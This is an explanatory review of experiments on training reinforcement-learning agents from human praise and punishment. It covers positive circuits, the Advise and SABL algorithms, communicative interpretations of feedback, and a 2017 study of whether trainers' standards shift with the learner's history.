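Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83.3%) created a positive circuit. (The article's overview gives 86.6%, but its results section gives the count of 35.) A positive circuit needn't trap an agent with a low γ. All ten trainers at γ = 0 created one, and their agents kept reaching the water. About half of the trainers who gave mostly negative feedback still created a positive circuit, because one loop with net positive feedback is enough. The trainers who created no positive circuits all gave less than 0.63 units of positive feedback for each unit of negative.

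### Does the learner change the trainer?

Only 28 of the 42 trainers gave mostly positive feedback, a much smaller majority than in the earlier studies. Every trainer with a discount factor of γ = 0 did so, as in the earlier experiments with TAMER, but most of those with γ = 0.99 or above gave mostly negative feedback. Because the researchers assigned the discount factors at random, the difference suggests that positivity is partly a response to the learner rather than a fixed amount that each person adds to every rating.

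In every group of trainers who used the same γ, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback than any agent that did. If trainers had only been reacting to poor performance, the failing agents should have received the most punishment. The idea that farsighted agents were punished more because they behaved worse therefore doesn't account for this pattern.

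Knox and Stone suggest two reasons. Generous trainers tended to fail when γ was high, which left mainly strict trainers among those who succeeded. Trainers may also have changed their methods after seeing what worked. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key had an effect. This conclusion was reasonable, because a farsighted agent that is punished at every step can only stop the punishment by reaching the goal, so it learns to hurry there.

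A learner therefore can't correct for positivity by subtracting the average surplus found in an earlier experiment. Subtracting the surplus from trainers of myopic agents would overcorrect the feedback of many people training farsighted ones. The size of the shift is uncertain, though, because the researchers recruited ten people per group and excluded eight of the 50 for user errors, logging errors or too little feedback. Six of those eight came from the two groups with the highest γ. If people whose robots didn't respond to them were more likely to give up, the exclusions could have affected the comparison.

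Designers could also remove positive circuits by making every rating negative. Knox and Stone reject this because it works only if every way of ending the task is good. The agent would hurry towards any ending, and the trainer could no longer teach it that some endings are failures.

### Turning the goal into a way back to the start

*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) tested a continuing task as a remedy. When the robot reached the water, the algorithm treated its return to the start as an ordinary move, so praise from the next trip could count in favour of having reached the water on this one. Finishing no longer cut the robot off from further praise, and a faster route brought it back sooner to the parts of the grid where the trainer gave generous praise.

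The researchers recruited 25 people for each γ and kept between 20 and 23 per group. The robot reached the water five times within 300 moves for 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The low success rate at γ = 1 was expected, because without discounting, total reward in a task that never ends can grow without limit, and the agent then has no sound way to compare totals. No difference between groups was significant at the 5% level, although the one between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.0574).

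At γ = 0.9 and below, praise no longer went with failure. Trainers who gave a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback tended to have more successful robots, as one would expect if good behaviour earns praise. Among fully successful trainers, the ratio had no significant correlation with γ once the researchers left out the γ = 1 group. The mostly negative feedback in the first experiment therefore seems to have depended on both a farsighted agent and a task that ended.

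Even if γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 both work in a continuing task, a designer has a reason to choose the farsighted agent over the simpler myopic one, because it can learn more from the same kind of feedback. A myopic agent has to learn the trainer's opinion of each action in each square, so in an unfamiliar square it has little information for choosing an action. A farsighted agent can learn that a particular place is worth reaching and then work out how to get there.

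Knox and Stone tested this on the robots that had already reached the water five times. They first started each robot from ten different squares off the best route. Of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. They then blocked the usual route two squares from the water. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way within 100 moves, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1 and none at γ = 0 or 0.7.

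The second test is fairly good evidence that the robots had learned more than a list of approved moves. The first test is harder to interpret, because the groups may have had different amounts of experience with the ten squares during training. Farsightedness alone didn't make the robots reliable, since ten of the 19 robots at γ = 0.99 failed even in the second test.

### Praise can still keep an agent near home

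VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every square because there are only 30. In larger tasks, an algorithm usually has to concentrate on the states the agent can reach soon. To imitate this restriction, Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly updates the values along possible 40-move routes from the agent's current square. It used the same kind of rating model, and γ was again 0.99.

In the continuing task, robots first reached the water after a median of 70 moves with VI-TAMER and 250 with aVI-TAMER. Significantly fewer robots with aVI-TAMER reached it ten times (p = 0.0001). The new algorithm, aVI-TAMER, also made fewer updates per move, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the difference, because four times as many updates would have extended its thorough search by less than one move.

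They suspect that excess praise was again doing harm, but in a different way. Every value starts at 0. When the trainer's feedback is mostly positive, the values of familiar squares rise each time the algorithm updates them. Squares the robot has not reached stay at 0 and look worse, so the robot returns to familiar squares, which then receive even more updates. The trainer can't praise the robot for moves near the water because it never gets there. In maps of the learned values, many distant squares are still at 0, which fits this account.

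This is consistent with the proof that a constant makes no difference in a continuing task. The proof is about the true totals of policies, which the constant raises by the same amount in every state. But an algorithm that updates only some of the states adds the constant only to its estimates for those states. At γ = 0.99, an extra 0.5 per step can eventually raise the estimated value of a familiar square by 50, while the estimate for an unexplored square stays the same.

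Starting all the values high would encourage the robot to explore, but it would spend a long time trying moves that the trainer had discouraged. Trainers might reasonably conclude that it wasn't learning. Knox and Stone suggested a milder version, in which the rating model starts at an estimate of the average rating, but did not test it.

With aVI-TAMER, the continuing task had no clear overall advantage over one that ended at the water. After completing a perfect trip, four of 11 robots got worse in the continuing task, compared with seven of nine in the task that ended, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.0923).

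Mountain car gave a somewhat better result. Making the task a continuing one improved performance with the 19 fixed rating models at every tested γ from 0.3 upwards, by up to 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99. Performance was still poor above γ = 0.9. The best average, at γ = 0.7, beat the myopic agent's by only 8.4 steps, which was not significant. On this evidence, designers of complex tasks have little to gain from a farsighted agent until someone finds a better way to update its values.

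### Adding a way to fail

In the original grid, a trainer could succeed by punishing every move. Knox and Stone's last experiment removed that option by adding a black pit closer to the start than the water. Falling in sent the robot back to the start. If the task ends at either the pit or the water and the trainer punishes every move, the robot's quickest way to stop the punishment is to jump into the pit.

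The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups, which combined either VI-TAMER or aVI-TAMER with a task that either ended or continued. Between 14 and 16 people remained in each group, and γ was 0.99 throughout. With VI-TAMER, significantly more robots reached the water ten times in the continuing task than in the one that ended (p < 0.0001). This is the strongest evidence for the remedy, because the earlier comparison used experiments run at different times with different groups of people.

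The harm from local updates was less clear this time. In the continuing task, VI-TAMER's robots first reached the water sooner than aVI-TAMER's (p = 0.0257), but the two algorithms did not differ significantly in how many robots reached it ten times (p = 0.2635). Knox and Stone think the pit may have helped by giving the robots an intermediate place to visit, where they could collect feedback on squares farther from the start.

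In the task that ended, aVI-TAMER did better than VI-TAMER (p = 0.0365 for reaching the water ten times), probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits. If maximising the ratings leads away from the goal, an agent that maximises them badly may reach the goal more often. So an engineer who improved the algorithm without changing what it maximised could make the robot perform worse.

Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for practical applications and suggest farsighted learning in continuing tasks as a direction for research. The theory behind positive circuits applies to any task that ends and contains a loop whose total reward is positive and large enough. The experimental evidence on how often people create such loops, and how much harm the loops do, is narrower. All the live comparisons used small groups and grids of about 30 squares, and the only other task was mountain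 car.

The results may also depend on the researchers' decision to count one key as +1 and the other as −1, which they did not tell the trainers. Under this scheme, a loop that earns three presses of the reward key and two of the punishment key totals +1. If each punishment had counted as −2, the same loop would have totalled −1 and would not have been a positive circuit.

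## 2013 to 2019: reading praise, criticism and silence as messages

A trainer who says "good" may be telling the agent that it did the right thing, rather than giving it an amount of reward. The agent can then use the message as evidence about the target policy, and its designer doesn't have to decide how many rewards one punishment cancels. Between 2013 and 2019, computer scientists built several learners on this idea, and psychologists tested whether it describes how people teach.

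### Policy Shaping

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent that plays a game for points and sometimes also has its actions labeled "right" or "wrong" by a person. Its algorithm, Advise, assumes that the person knows the right action and that each label is correct with probability C, the *consistency* of the feedback.

Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. The probability of those labels is C^r × (1 − C)^w if the action is right, and (1 − C)^r × C^w if it is wrong. Dividing both by C^w × (1 − C)^w leaves only the difference Δ = r − w. If the agent starts with no opinion, the probability that the action is right is therefore

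P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one more "right" label than "wrong" gives a probability of 80%, two more give about 94% and three more give 98.5%. Eleven "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones also give 80%. At C = 0.5, the labels are no better than coin flips, and the probability stays at 50%.

Advise also assumes that each state has only one right action, so a label in favour of one action counts against the others. An action's weight is C^Δ for its own labels, multiplied by (1 − C)^Δ for each other action's labels. If three actions have Δ values of 2, 1 and 0, and C is 0.8, their probabilities are 76%, 19% and 5%. The second action's probability has fallen from one in three to 19%, even though the trainer has praised it.

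If a lenient trainer gave every action one extra "right" label, these three percentages wouldn't change. But a trainer can praise only what the agent does, so extra praise favours whichever actions the agent happens to repeat, and Advise cannot detect the leniency.

The agent also uses its own experience of the game to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the probabilities from experience are 60% for left and 40% for right, but those from the labels are 20% for left and 80% for right, the products are 0.12 for left and 0.32 for right, and the agent goes right about 73% of the time.

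One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that counting labels converts them into values after all. The arithmetic does do this, but the agent never adds labels from one state to those from another. A robot praised for stepping forward in a corridor therefore has no reason to step back and repeat the move for more praise, which would only make it surer that stepping forward is correct.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They used a program in place of the trainer to control how often labels arrived and how often the labels were wrong. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the score of the same learner without labels. With a correct label after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. Reward shaping, which adds a number for each label to the game's own reward, scored 0.54 and 0.11. Advise had the best score in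 six of the eight combinations of game and label quality.

The comparison favoured Advise somewhat, because it was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings the researchers had tuned for perfect labels. But reward shaping also had the problem Knox and Stone had described. In Frogger, it could send the agent into endless loops when labels were rare or unreliable, unless each label was worth no more than one point. In Pac-Man, the character went back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

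### Human teachers and their silence

The simulated trainer produced labels exactly as Advise assumed, so these results couldn't show whether real people's feedback fits the model. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, collected labels from 26 volunteers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone rated the same actions, and a learning agent then used each person's labels over 1,000 games. The researchers set C to 0.7.

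On the harder of two boards, the agent averaged 354 points a game without labels, 372 with labels from a program and 413 with labels from people. The researchers had expected the program's labels to help more. But the program used one reliable winning strategy and labeled actions from other winning strategies as bad. The result shows that people's labels were useful, but outperforming this program was not a demanding test.

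The volunteers were silent 30% of the time on average, and Advise ignores silence. Cederborg and colleagues therefore tried counting each silence as "good" or as "bad". Counting it as "good" improved learning on both boards. After the first ratings, they had told 13 of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Counting silence as "good" worked better even for the second group.

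Counting silence as approval may have helped mainly because it encouraged the agent to copy competent play, and not necessarily because people tend to be silent when they approve. The researchers had played the games shown in the videos, and their moves were much better than random ones. An agent that treated every action in the videos as good, whatever the volunteers had said, learned significantly better than one that treated every action as bad.

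### A model of when trainers stay silent

A trainer's silence can mean opposite things, depending on how that trainer gives feedback. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and withhold them otherwise, so a dog that gets nothing has probably made a mistake. If the trainer only scolds, silence probably means the dog did well. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) introduced two algorithms that account for this difference, and *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes them in full.

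The basic algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), assumes that the trainer first judges whether an action was right and misjudges it with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was right stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praises it. A trainer who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it. The table gives the probability of each response and an example with ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9.

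| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong | Example: right | Example: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The trainer in the example usually praises right actions and ignores wrong ones. Silence is therefore evidence of a mistake, by 0.82 to 0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. Praise is evidence that the action was right, by 9 to 1.

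SABL starts by treating every action as equally likely to be the right one for the situation. After each response, it multiplies each action's probability by the chance of that response if that action were the right one, then rescales. With four possible actions, each starts at 25%. If the agent tries one and this trainer says nothing, that action's probability falls to about 7% and the others rise to 31% each, whereas Advise would have ignored the step.

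If the trainer's habits were reversed, with μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1, silence would be 4.6 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, so it would suggest that the action was right. If both were 0.1, silence would be equally likely after right and wrong actions and would carry no information.

### How many trainers use each strategy?

Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog had to run to the correct side. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers measured how often each trainer was silent after right and wrong actions, and used a cut-off of one half to sort the sessions into four strategies.

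| Strategy | Usual response to a right action | Usual response to a wrong action | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praise | Punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

The volunteer sessions came from 105 people, many of whom trained more than one dog. The last column adds up three studies with paid workers, in which the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. It leaves out sessions in which the learner learned less than half the task.

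Reward-focused training made up 55% of the volunteer sessions but only 11% of the paid ones. Some of the volunteers came from online dog-training groups, and in the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to use this strategy. The agent's appearance made no significant difference. A learner therefore can't assume that silence means the same thing from different groups of trainers, although it can reasonably expect few people to punish mistakes and ignore successes.

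Trainers also made few mistakes. From the explicit feedback, Loftin and colleagues estimated the error rate ε at 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 in one of the paid studies.

### Working out the trainer's strategy

SABL needs to know μ+ and μ− in advance. The adaptive version, I-SABL (Inferring SABL), estimates them during training. Suppose the trainer's praise has already established that the dog should run left when a rat appears on the left. The algorithm can then check whether the trainer punished the dog or said nothing when it ran elsewhere. If the trainer usually said nothing, silence when rats appear in other places probably also means the dog made a mistake.

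I-SABL does this in a repeated calculation. It starts with a random guess at the target policy and works out how well every combination of μ+ and μ− between 0 and 1 would explain the feedback so far. It then averages over the combinations, giving the most weight to those that fit best, and chooses a new action for each situation. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The chosen action is the one with the highest score on

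α(praises − punishments) + β(silences)

Here α is the weight of one explicit response and β is the weight of one silence. If the algorithm were certain of the strategy in the earlier example, α would be the logarithm of 9, about 2.2, and β would be the logarithm of 0.18/0.82, about −1.5. Three silences would then slightly outweigh two praises. With a punishment-focused trainer β would be positive, and with a balanced trainer it would be close to zero.

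The algorithm still needs some explicit feedback, because a long silence could equally mean that a reward-focused trainer has a bad agent or that a punishment-focused trainer has a good one.

### Do these learners do better?

In the first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two algorithms that counted praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, as TAMER did, and the other counted it as 0, as Cobot did. The agent learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two (p < 0.01).

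This is evidence for treating feedback as a message, but the study didn't test whether interpreting silence helps. SABL assumed a balanced strategy in this study, so it ignored silence, like the other algorithms. SABL also handled repeated key presses differently. If a trainer pressed several keys after one action, it used only the last, which let people correct a slip, while the other algorithms added all the presses together. The study doesn't show how much of SABL's advantage came from this smaller difference.

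The second study tested whether interpreting silence helps the agent learn. It compared I-SABL with the same balanced version of SABL among 43 people, of whom 26 completed at least one session. The agent learned the whole task in 50% of the sessions with I-SABL and 23% of those with SABL (p < 0.01). The two hardly differed in how quickly they learned the first half or three quarters of the task, which makes sense because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence.

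The size of the benefit probably depends on who is training. In this study, 62 of the 83 sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, so silence was unusually informative. I-SABL would have helped less with the paid workers, most of whom gave explicit feedback after both right and wrong actions.

The rat task also couldn't produce a positive circuit, because the dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared. Loftin and colleagues then tested their algorithms with a simulated trainer on a sequential task, a 15-by-15 grid with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle that the trainer might want the agent to avoid. With a reward-focused trainer, I-SABL took an average of 69 steps to identify the target policy, about the same as a version of SABL that was given the trainer's strategy. SABL took 153 steps if it assumed a balanced trainer. If it assumed a punishment-focused one,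 it failed in most runs, because it treated the silence after each mistake as approval.

In the grid, the algorithms considered only policies that were the best way to reach some goal. Knox and Stone had found that farsighted learners can act sensibly in places where they have had no feedback. Restricting the policies gives the agent the same advantage without making it try to accumulate praise.

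In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) tried a similar method with 30 paid workers, who taught a virtual dog commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog learned the right behaviour in 90% of the tasks. The study had no comparison algorithm, so it shows only that ordinary people can train such a learner.

### What do people expect a learner to do with a reward?

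An algorithm can benefit from treating feedback as a message even if the trainer meant it as an incentive. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked whether trainers intend feedback as an incentive or a message. Parents who give a child a sticker for using the toilet may intend the sticker as reinforcement, expecting the child to want more stickers, or as communication, expecting the child to realise that using the toilet was correct.

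Both explanations predict the same feedback for a single choice, but they predict different feedback when the task contains a loop. Someone teaching a reward-maximising learner should avoid giving feedback that adds up to a positive total around the loop, while someone labelling actions as right or wrong has no reason to avoid it.

The experiment used a grid of nine squares. A dog started in the lower left corner and had to walk up a path and along the top row to a house in the upper right corner, staying off the four garden squares. After each move, the participant set a slider between −1 and +1, with points labeled as a mild electric shock, a scolding, nothing, praise, and a few treats.

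From its starting point, the dog could walk up twice and right once along the path, then down twice through the garden and left back onto the path. Four of these moves are correct and two are wrong, so a teacher who gave +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one would give the dog a total of +2 per lap.

In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 moves by 24 different dogs, which covered every possible move on the grid. Their ratings for the lap added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

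Participants might have been picturing a dog that couldn't think beyond the next treat, in which case positive circuits would do no harm. The longer article, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), reports answers that count against this. Asked whether a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises or nothing at all, 35 of the 39 participants chose the scoldings and praises. The answers aren't conclusive, though, because people can believe that a dog would like that sequence without believing that it could plan a detour through the garden to get it.

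Across all 24 moves, participants rewarded and punished about equally, with an average rating of −0.03, so the positive circuits didn't depend on a general surplus of praise either.

The scale could have confused people by mixing shocks and treats, which look like incentives, with scolding and praise, which look like messages. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half used a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used a purely verbal one, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people created a positive circuit, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

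Even so, many people did not label actions as right or wrong as the communication hypothesis predicts. When the researchers grouped the first 39 participants by their pattern of ratings, 15 closely fitted the prediction. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. Only five of these 16 failed to mention the house when describing the task, so misunderstanding the task can't explain most of these ratings. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first and to find the house later. Whatever their reason, an algorithm such as SABL would treat their praise for walking away from the house as evidence that this was the correct action.

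### Praise that fades

These participants had rated isolated moves by dogs they would never see again. Ho and colleagues next asked 37 people to train one dog over eight "days". The researchers had scripted the dog to improve whatever the participants did, perform perfectly on days six and seven, and walk the lap through the garden on day eight. Ratings for the lap now averaged +0.67, and 24 of the 37 participants gave it a positive total.

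Praise for the right steps had fallen over the days, so the lap might stop earning net praise if the dog behaved well for long enough beforehand. In a further experiment, 41 people trained a dog that was perfect for seven days before it walked the lap. This time the lap earned an average of +0.19, which did not differ significantly from zero. The right steps in the lap still earned about +0.43 each.

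Ho and colleagues consider the fading praise further evidence for communication, because teachers who thought in terms of incentives could have cut it much sooner. But the fading is also a problem for their model, because if praise only means "that was right", a right step deserves the same praise on the twelfth day as on the second. They acknowledge in the 2015 paper that the model does not fully explain the decline.

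In the last set of experiments, people trained agents that actually learned from the feedback. Some agents maximised reward and others treated it as a signal, and participants saw them as either dogs or preschool children. Ho and colleagues conclude from all three sets that people are strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments to communicate. Learners may share this view of feedback. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the message.

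### A fixed meaning for each rating

Advise and SABL both assume that whether an action is right depends on the state and the target policy, not on how well the agent currently behaves. SABL lets trainers differ in how often they praise, punish or stay silent, but each trainer's μ+ and μ− stay fixed throughout a session.

Some of Loftin and colleagues' trainers broke this rule. One praised every correct run at first, but only some once the dog had improved. With the earlier example values, five praises followed by eight silences would make SABL favour an untried action over the one the trainer had taught. I-SABL would reduce the error by raising its estimate of μ+, but it would still use one estimate for both the early praise and the later silence.

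Advise and SABL also can't represent *policy-dependent* feedback, in which a change from praise to punishment carries information about the agent's progress. Suppose a trainer praises a mediocre action ten times while it is an improvement, then punishes it ten times once the agent can do better. Advise gives the action a 50% probability of being optimal, the same as if the 20 labels had arrived in random order.

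Trainers seem to keep track of that progress. In Ho and colleagues' eight-day experiment, participants' ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its scripted ability at 0.95 on average. The 2015 paper suggests extending the model to include the teacher's beliefs about what the learner has already learned.

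## The 2017 dog-training experiment: does the standard move with the learner?

A trainer who praises an agent less as it improves may have raised their standard, or may be tired. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the decline in feedback in earlier studies fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers need people to rate the same action after watching an agent behave in different ways. Two earlier studies suggested that an agent's history matters, but neither made that comparison.

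In one study, *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, 2008), people talked without a script to a robotic dinosaur while it chose toy buildings to knock down. They varied their vocal input depending on how the robot had performed so far. The researchers concluded that this contradicts a common assumption in reinforcement learning, that the reward function never changes and doesn't depend on how the learner reached its current state. However, not all of this speech was feedback. People also gave *direction* before the robot acted and *guidance* as it showed what it was about to do. A teacher who gives more directions to a struggling robot is responding to its history, but may still judge every action by the same standard.

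For *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train TAMER agents to play Tetris. Participants could train their agents as often as they liked over seven days. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines their agent had cleared in its current and earlier games, and the other 19 saw the game and a chart of how uncertain the agent was about its moves.

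People who saw the past scores trained for 565% more moves than those who saw only the game, and pressed the feedback keys 165% more often. Dividing average key presses by average moves gives them about 40% as many presses per move as the other group. This could be because they expected more from the agent, or because people who train for longer respond less often towards the end. Li and colleagues counted the responses but did not compare praise with punishment, so the study can't show whether the standard rose.

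It does suggest that a display can change what trainers pay attention to. People who saw the uncertainty chart gave 390% more feedback than those who saw only the game, yet their agents cleared fewer lines in the final test (645 against 927 per game, not a significant difference). Li and colleagues suspect that these trainers were trying to lower the uncertainty bars instead of improving the agent's play. A chart of past scores might likewise give trainers a reference point they wouldn't otherwise have used.

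### One step after three histories

The experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues kept the rated action the same and changed what came before it. People recruited through Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. The researchers told them that, because of earlier training, their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each behaviour:

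- A bad dog walked straight through the green squares to the goal.
- An alright dog went left, then up, then on to the goal. It avoided the green squares but didn't take the shortest route.
- A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green squares.

After every step, the participant set a slider that started in the middle. One side had labels for praise and treats, the other for a scolding and a mild electric shock. The software recorded the slider's position as a number from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at 0.

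Each participant watched the dog make three trips from the same starting square. The researchers had scripted all of them, so the feedback had no effect on the dog. The first two trips were both bad, both alright or both good, depending on the participant's group, and the third was always alright. The researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the third trip.

| Group | First two trips | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
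|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The ratings differed across the three groups (p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, the improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly from each other.

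MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many people took part when they describe the experiment. A rough calculation from the means, standard deviations and test results suggests about 15 to 20 people per group.

### How secure is the change of sign?

A trainer with a fixed scale would have given the step the same rating in every group. The gap of 28.1 points between the improving and steady groups is about 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the gap, because everyone had watched two short trips before the one that counted.

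The evidence that people praised the step in the improving group is weaker. The researchers had predicted a positive rating, so they used a one-sided test. A two-sided test with the same Z would give p ≈ 0.09, which is not significant at the 5% level.

The trainers also seem to have disagreed. Their median rating was +24, so the upper half of the ratings must have averaged at least +24. Since the overall average was +9.8, the lower half must have averaged −4.4 or less. Many people clearly praised the improvement, but some must have rated the same step negatively. An algorithm that assumes all trainers rate the same way would misread some of them.

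### What the advantage predicts

MacGlashan and colleagues propose the advantage as a model of such ratings. They illustrate it with three actions, where a₁ is the worst, a₂ is better and a₃ is the best. If the agent almost always takes a₁, the value of the state is close to Q(a₁), so the advantage of the middle action is

A(a₂) ≈ Q(a₂) − Q(a₁)

This is positive. If the agent almost always takes a₃, the advantage becomes Q(a₂) − Q(a₃), which is negative.

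For the steady group, the advantage is zero if the agent always takes a₂. The model therefore predicts a positive rating for the improving group, zero for the steady group and a negative rating for the degrading group.

Only the improving and degrading groups' ratings had the predicted sign. The steady group's mean rating was clearly negative and the lowest of all. Strictness alone can't explain this, because if every participant had subtracted 18 points from the advantage, the steady group's rating would fit, but the degrading group's should have been even lower.

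The order of the steady and degrading groups is uncertain, though. With 15 to 20 people in each, the degrading group's rating of the step could be anywhere from about 7 points lower to about 22 points higher than the steady group's, as a rough 95% range. There could still be a small penalty for getting worse, but probably not one as large as the 28-point gain for getting better. The data also show no sign of loss aversion.

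The steady group's negative rating is a more serious problem for the model, which predicts zero whatever rewards the trainer has in mind. Ratings deviated in the opposite direction in Ho and colleagues' experiment with a dog that had behaved perfectly for seven days. The four correct steps in its lap still averaged about +0.43. One of them, the step from the garden back onto the path, was new, but even if it had earned the maximum of +1, the three familiar steps would have averaged about +0.24.

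So people went on punishing a familiar mediocre step and praising familiar correct ones. Their ratings seem to have depended partly on a fixed standard and partly on history. This could mislead a learner that estimates the quality of behaviour by adding up rated changes. If the steady dog repeated its trip and kept getting −18 for the first step, the learner's estimate would fall by another 18 points each time, although the dog's behaviour hadn't changed.

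Even the improving group's praise fits the advantage only with an extra assumption, because Q counts only one new action before the agent returns to its usual policy. A bad dog that stepped left and then behaved as usual would presumably still head straight through the green squares to the goal, only later, so its step left would have a negative advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this problem in their illustration by assuming that the agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else. The people who praised the step may instead have taken it as a sign that the dog had learned a new route, and compared the whole route with the old one.

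### Other ways to explain the ratings

Several other explanations allow history to matter without making the rating an advantage. The table compares what they predict with the results.

| Explanation | Improving | Steady | Degrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale | Same in all groups | Same in all groups | Same in all groups |
| Advantage | Positive | Zero | Negative and lowest |
| Fixed standard plus a bonus for improvement | Higher than the others | Negative | Same as steady |
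| Punishment for failing to improve | Positive if the gain exceeds expectations | Negative | Negative and lowest |
| Feedback chosen for its effect on the dog | Positive | Strongly negative | Mildly negative |
| Mean rating in the experiment | +9.8 | −18.3 | −10.8 |

A fixed standard with a bonus for improvement fits the results well. The participants knew the dog should take the fastest safe route, and they had seen that route. The researchers chose the first step because it would reveal the change in behaviour, so the alright dog had probably already left the best route by then. Someone who compared the step with the target policy would have given it a negative rating.

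In symbols, if q is the quality of the behaviour now, m is its recent level, c is the trainer's fixed standard and b is the size of the bonus, the rating would be

h = (q − c) + b × max(q − m, 0)

The last term is zero unless the agent has improved. A base rating of −15 and a bonus of 25 points give +10 for the improving group and −15 for the other two, each within five points of that group's mean. This is only modest support, because two numbers were adjusted to fit three results. But it shows that the data can be explained without a standard that moves down as well as up.

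Trainers may also expect progress and punish an agent that makes none. Suppose the bad, alright and good trips have qualities of 2, 6 and 10, and the trainer expects each trip to be two points better than the last. The alright trip then earns +2 after bad trips, −2 after alright ones and −6 after good ones. This explains the steady group's negative rating, but the degrading group should then have given the lowest rating, and it did not. People may have excused a single lapse by a good dog, although the experiment did not test this.

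Participants' earlier feedback may also have affected their ratings on the third trip. By then, people in the steady group had already rated the same step twice. If they had scolded the dog both times, it had now ignored them twice, and they may have scolded it harder. The dog in the improving group seemed to have responded to training. Participants may therefore have been rating the dog's obedience as well as its skill. Comparing the steady group's ratings on all three trips would show whether they became harsher.

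The researchers' description of the dog could also have set the reference point. Participants in the improving group expected a bad dog and then watched two bad trips, so the experiment can't separate the description's effect from the behaviour's. The difference matters because a reference point set by a description may stay fixed while the agent learns, whereas policy-dependent feedback has to change as the agent's behaviour does. The two bad trips might also have made the next one look good by contrast, even if a different dog had made them.

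Finally, participants may have chosen feedback for its effect on the dog. They might have praised the first dog to encourage its progress, punished the second to break a habit, and punished the third only mildly because it already knew a better route. This explanation fits the order of all three mean ratings, but it is hard to test on these data because some teaching method could explain almost any pattern of ratings. If it is correct, the learner needs to know both what the trainer thinks of the behaviour and how the trainer thinks dogs learn.

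### How later work uses the finding

Researchers still cite the experiment for more than it shows. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review states that trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current competence "rather than absolute performance", and that an advantage represents such feedback better than a reward does. Results from the improving group support the idea that trainers reward improvement. But the steady group's negative ratings suggest that absolute performance still affects feedback. The mismatch in that group is also the main evidence against modeling the feedback as a pure advantage.

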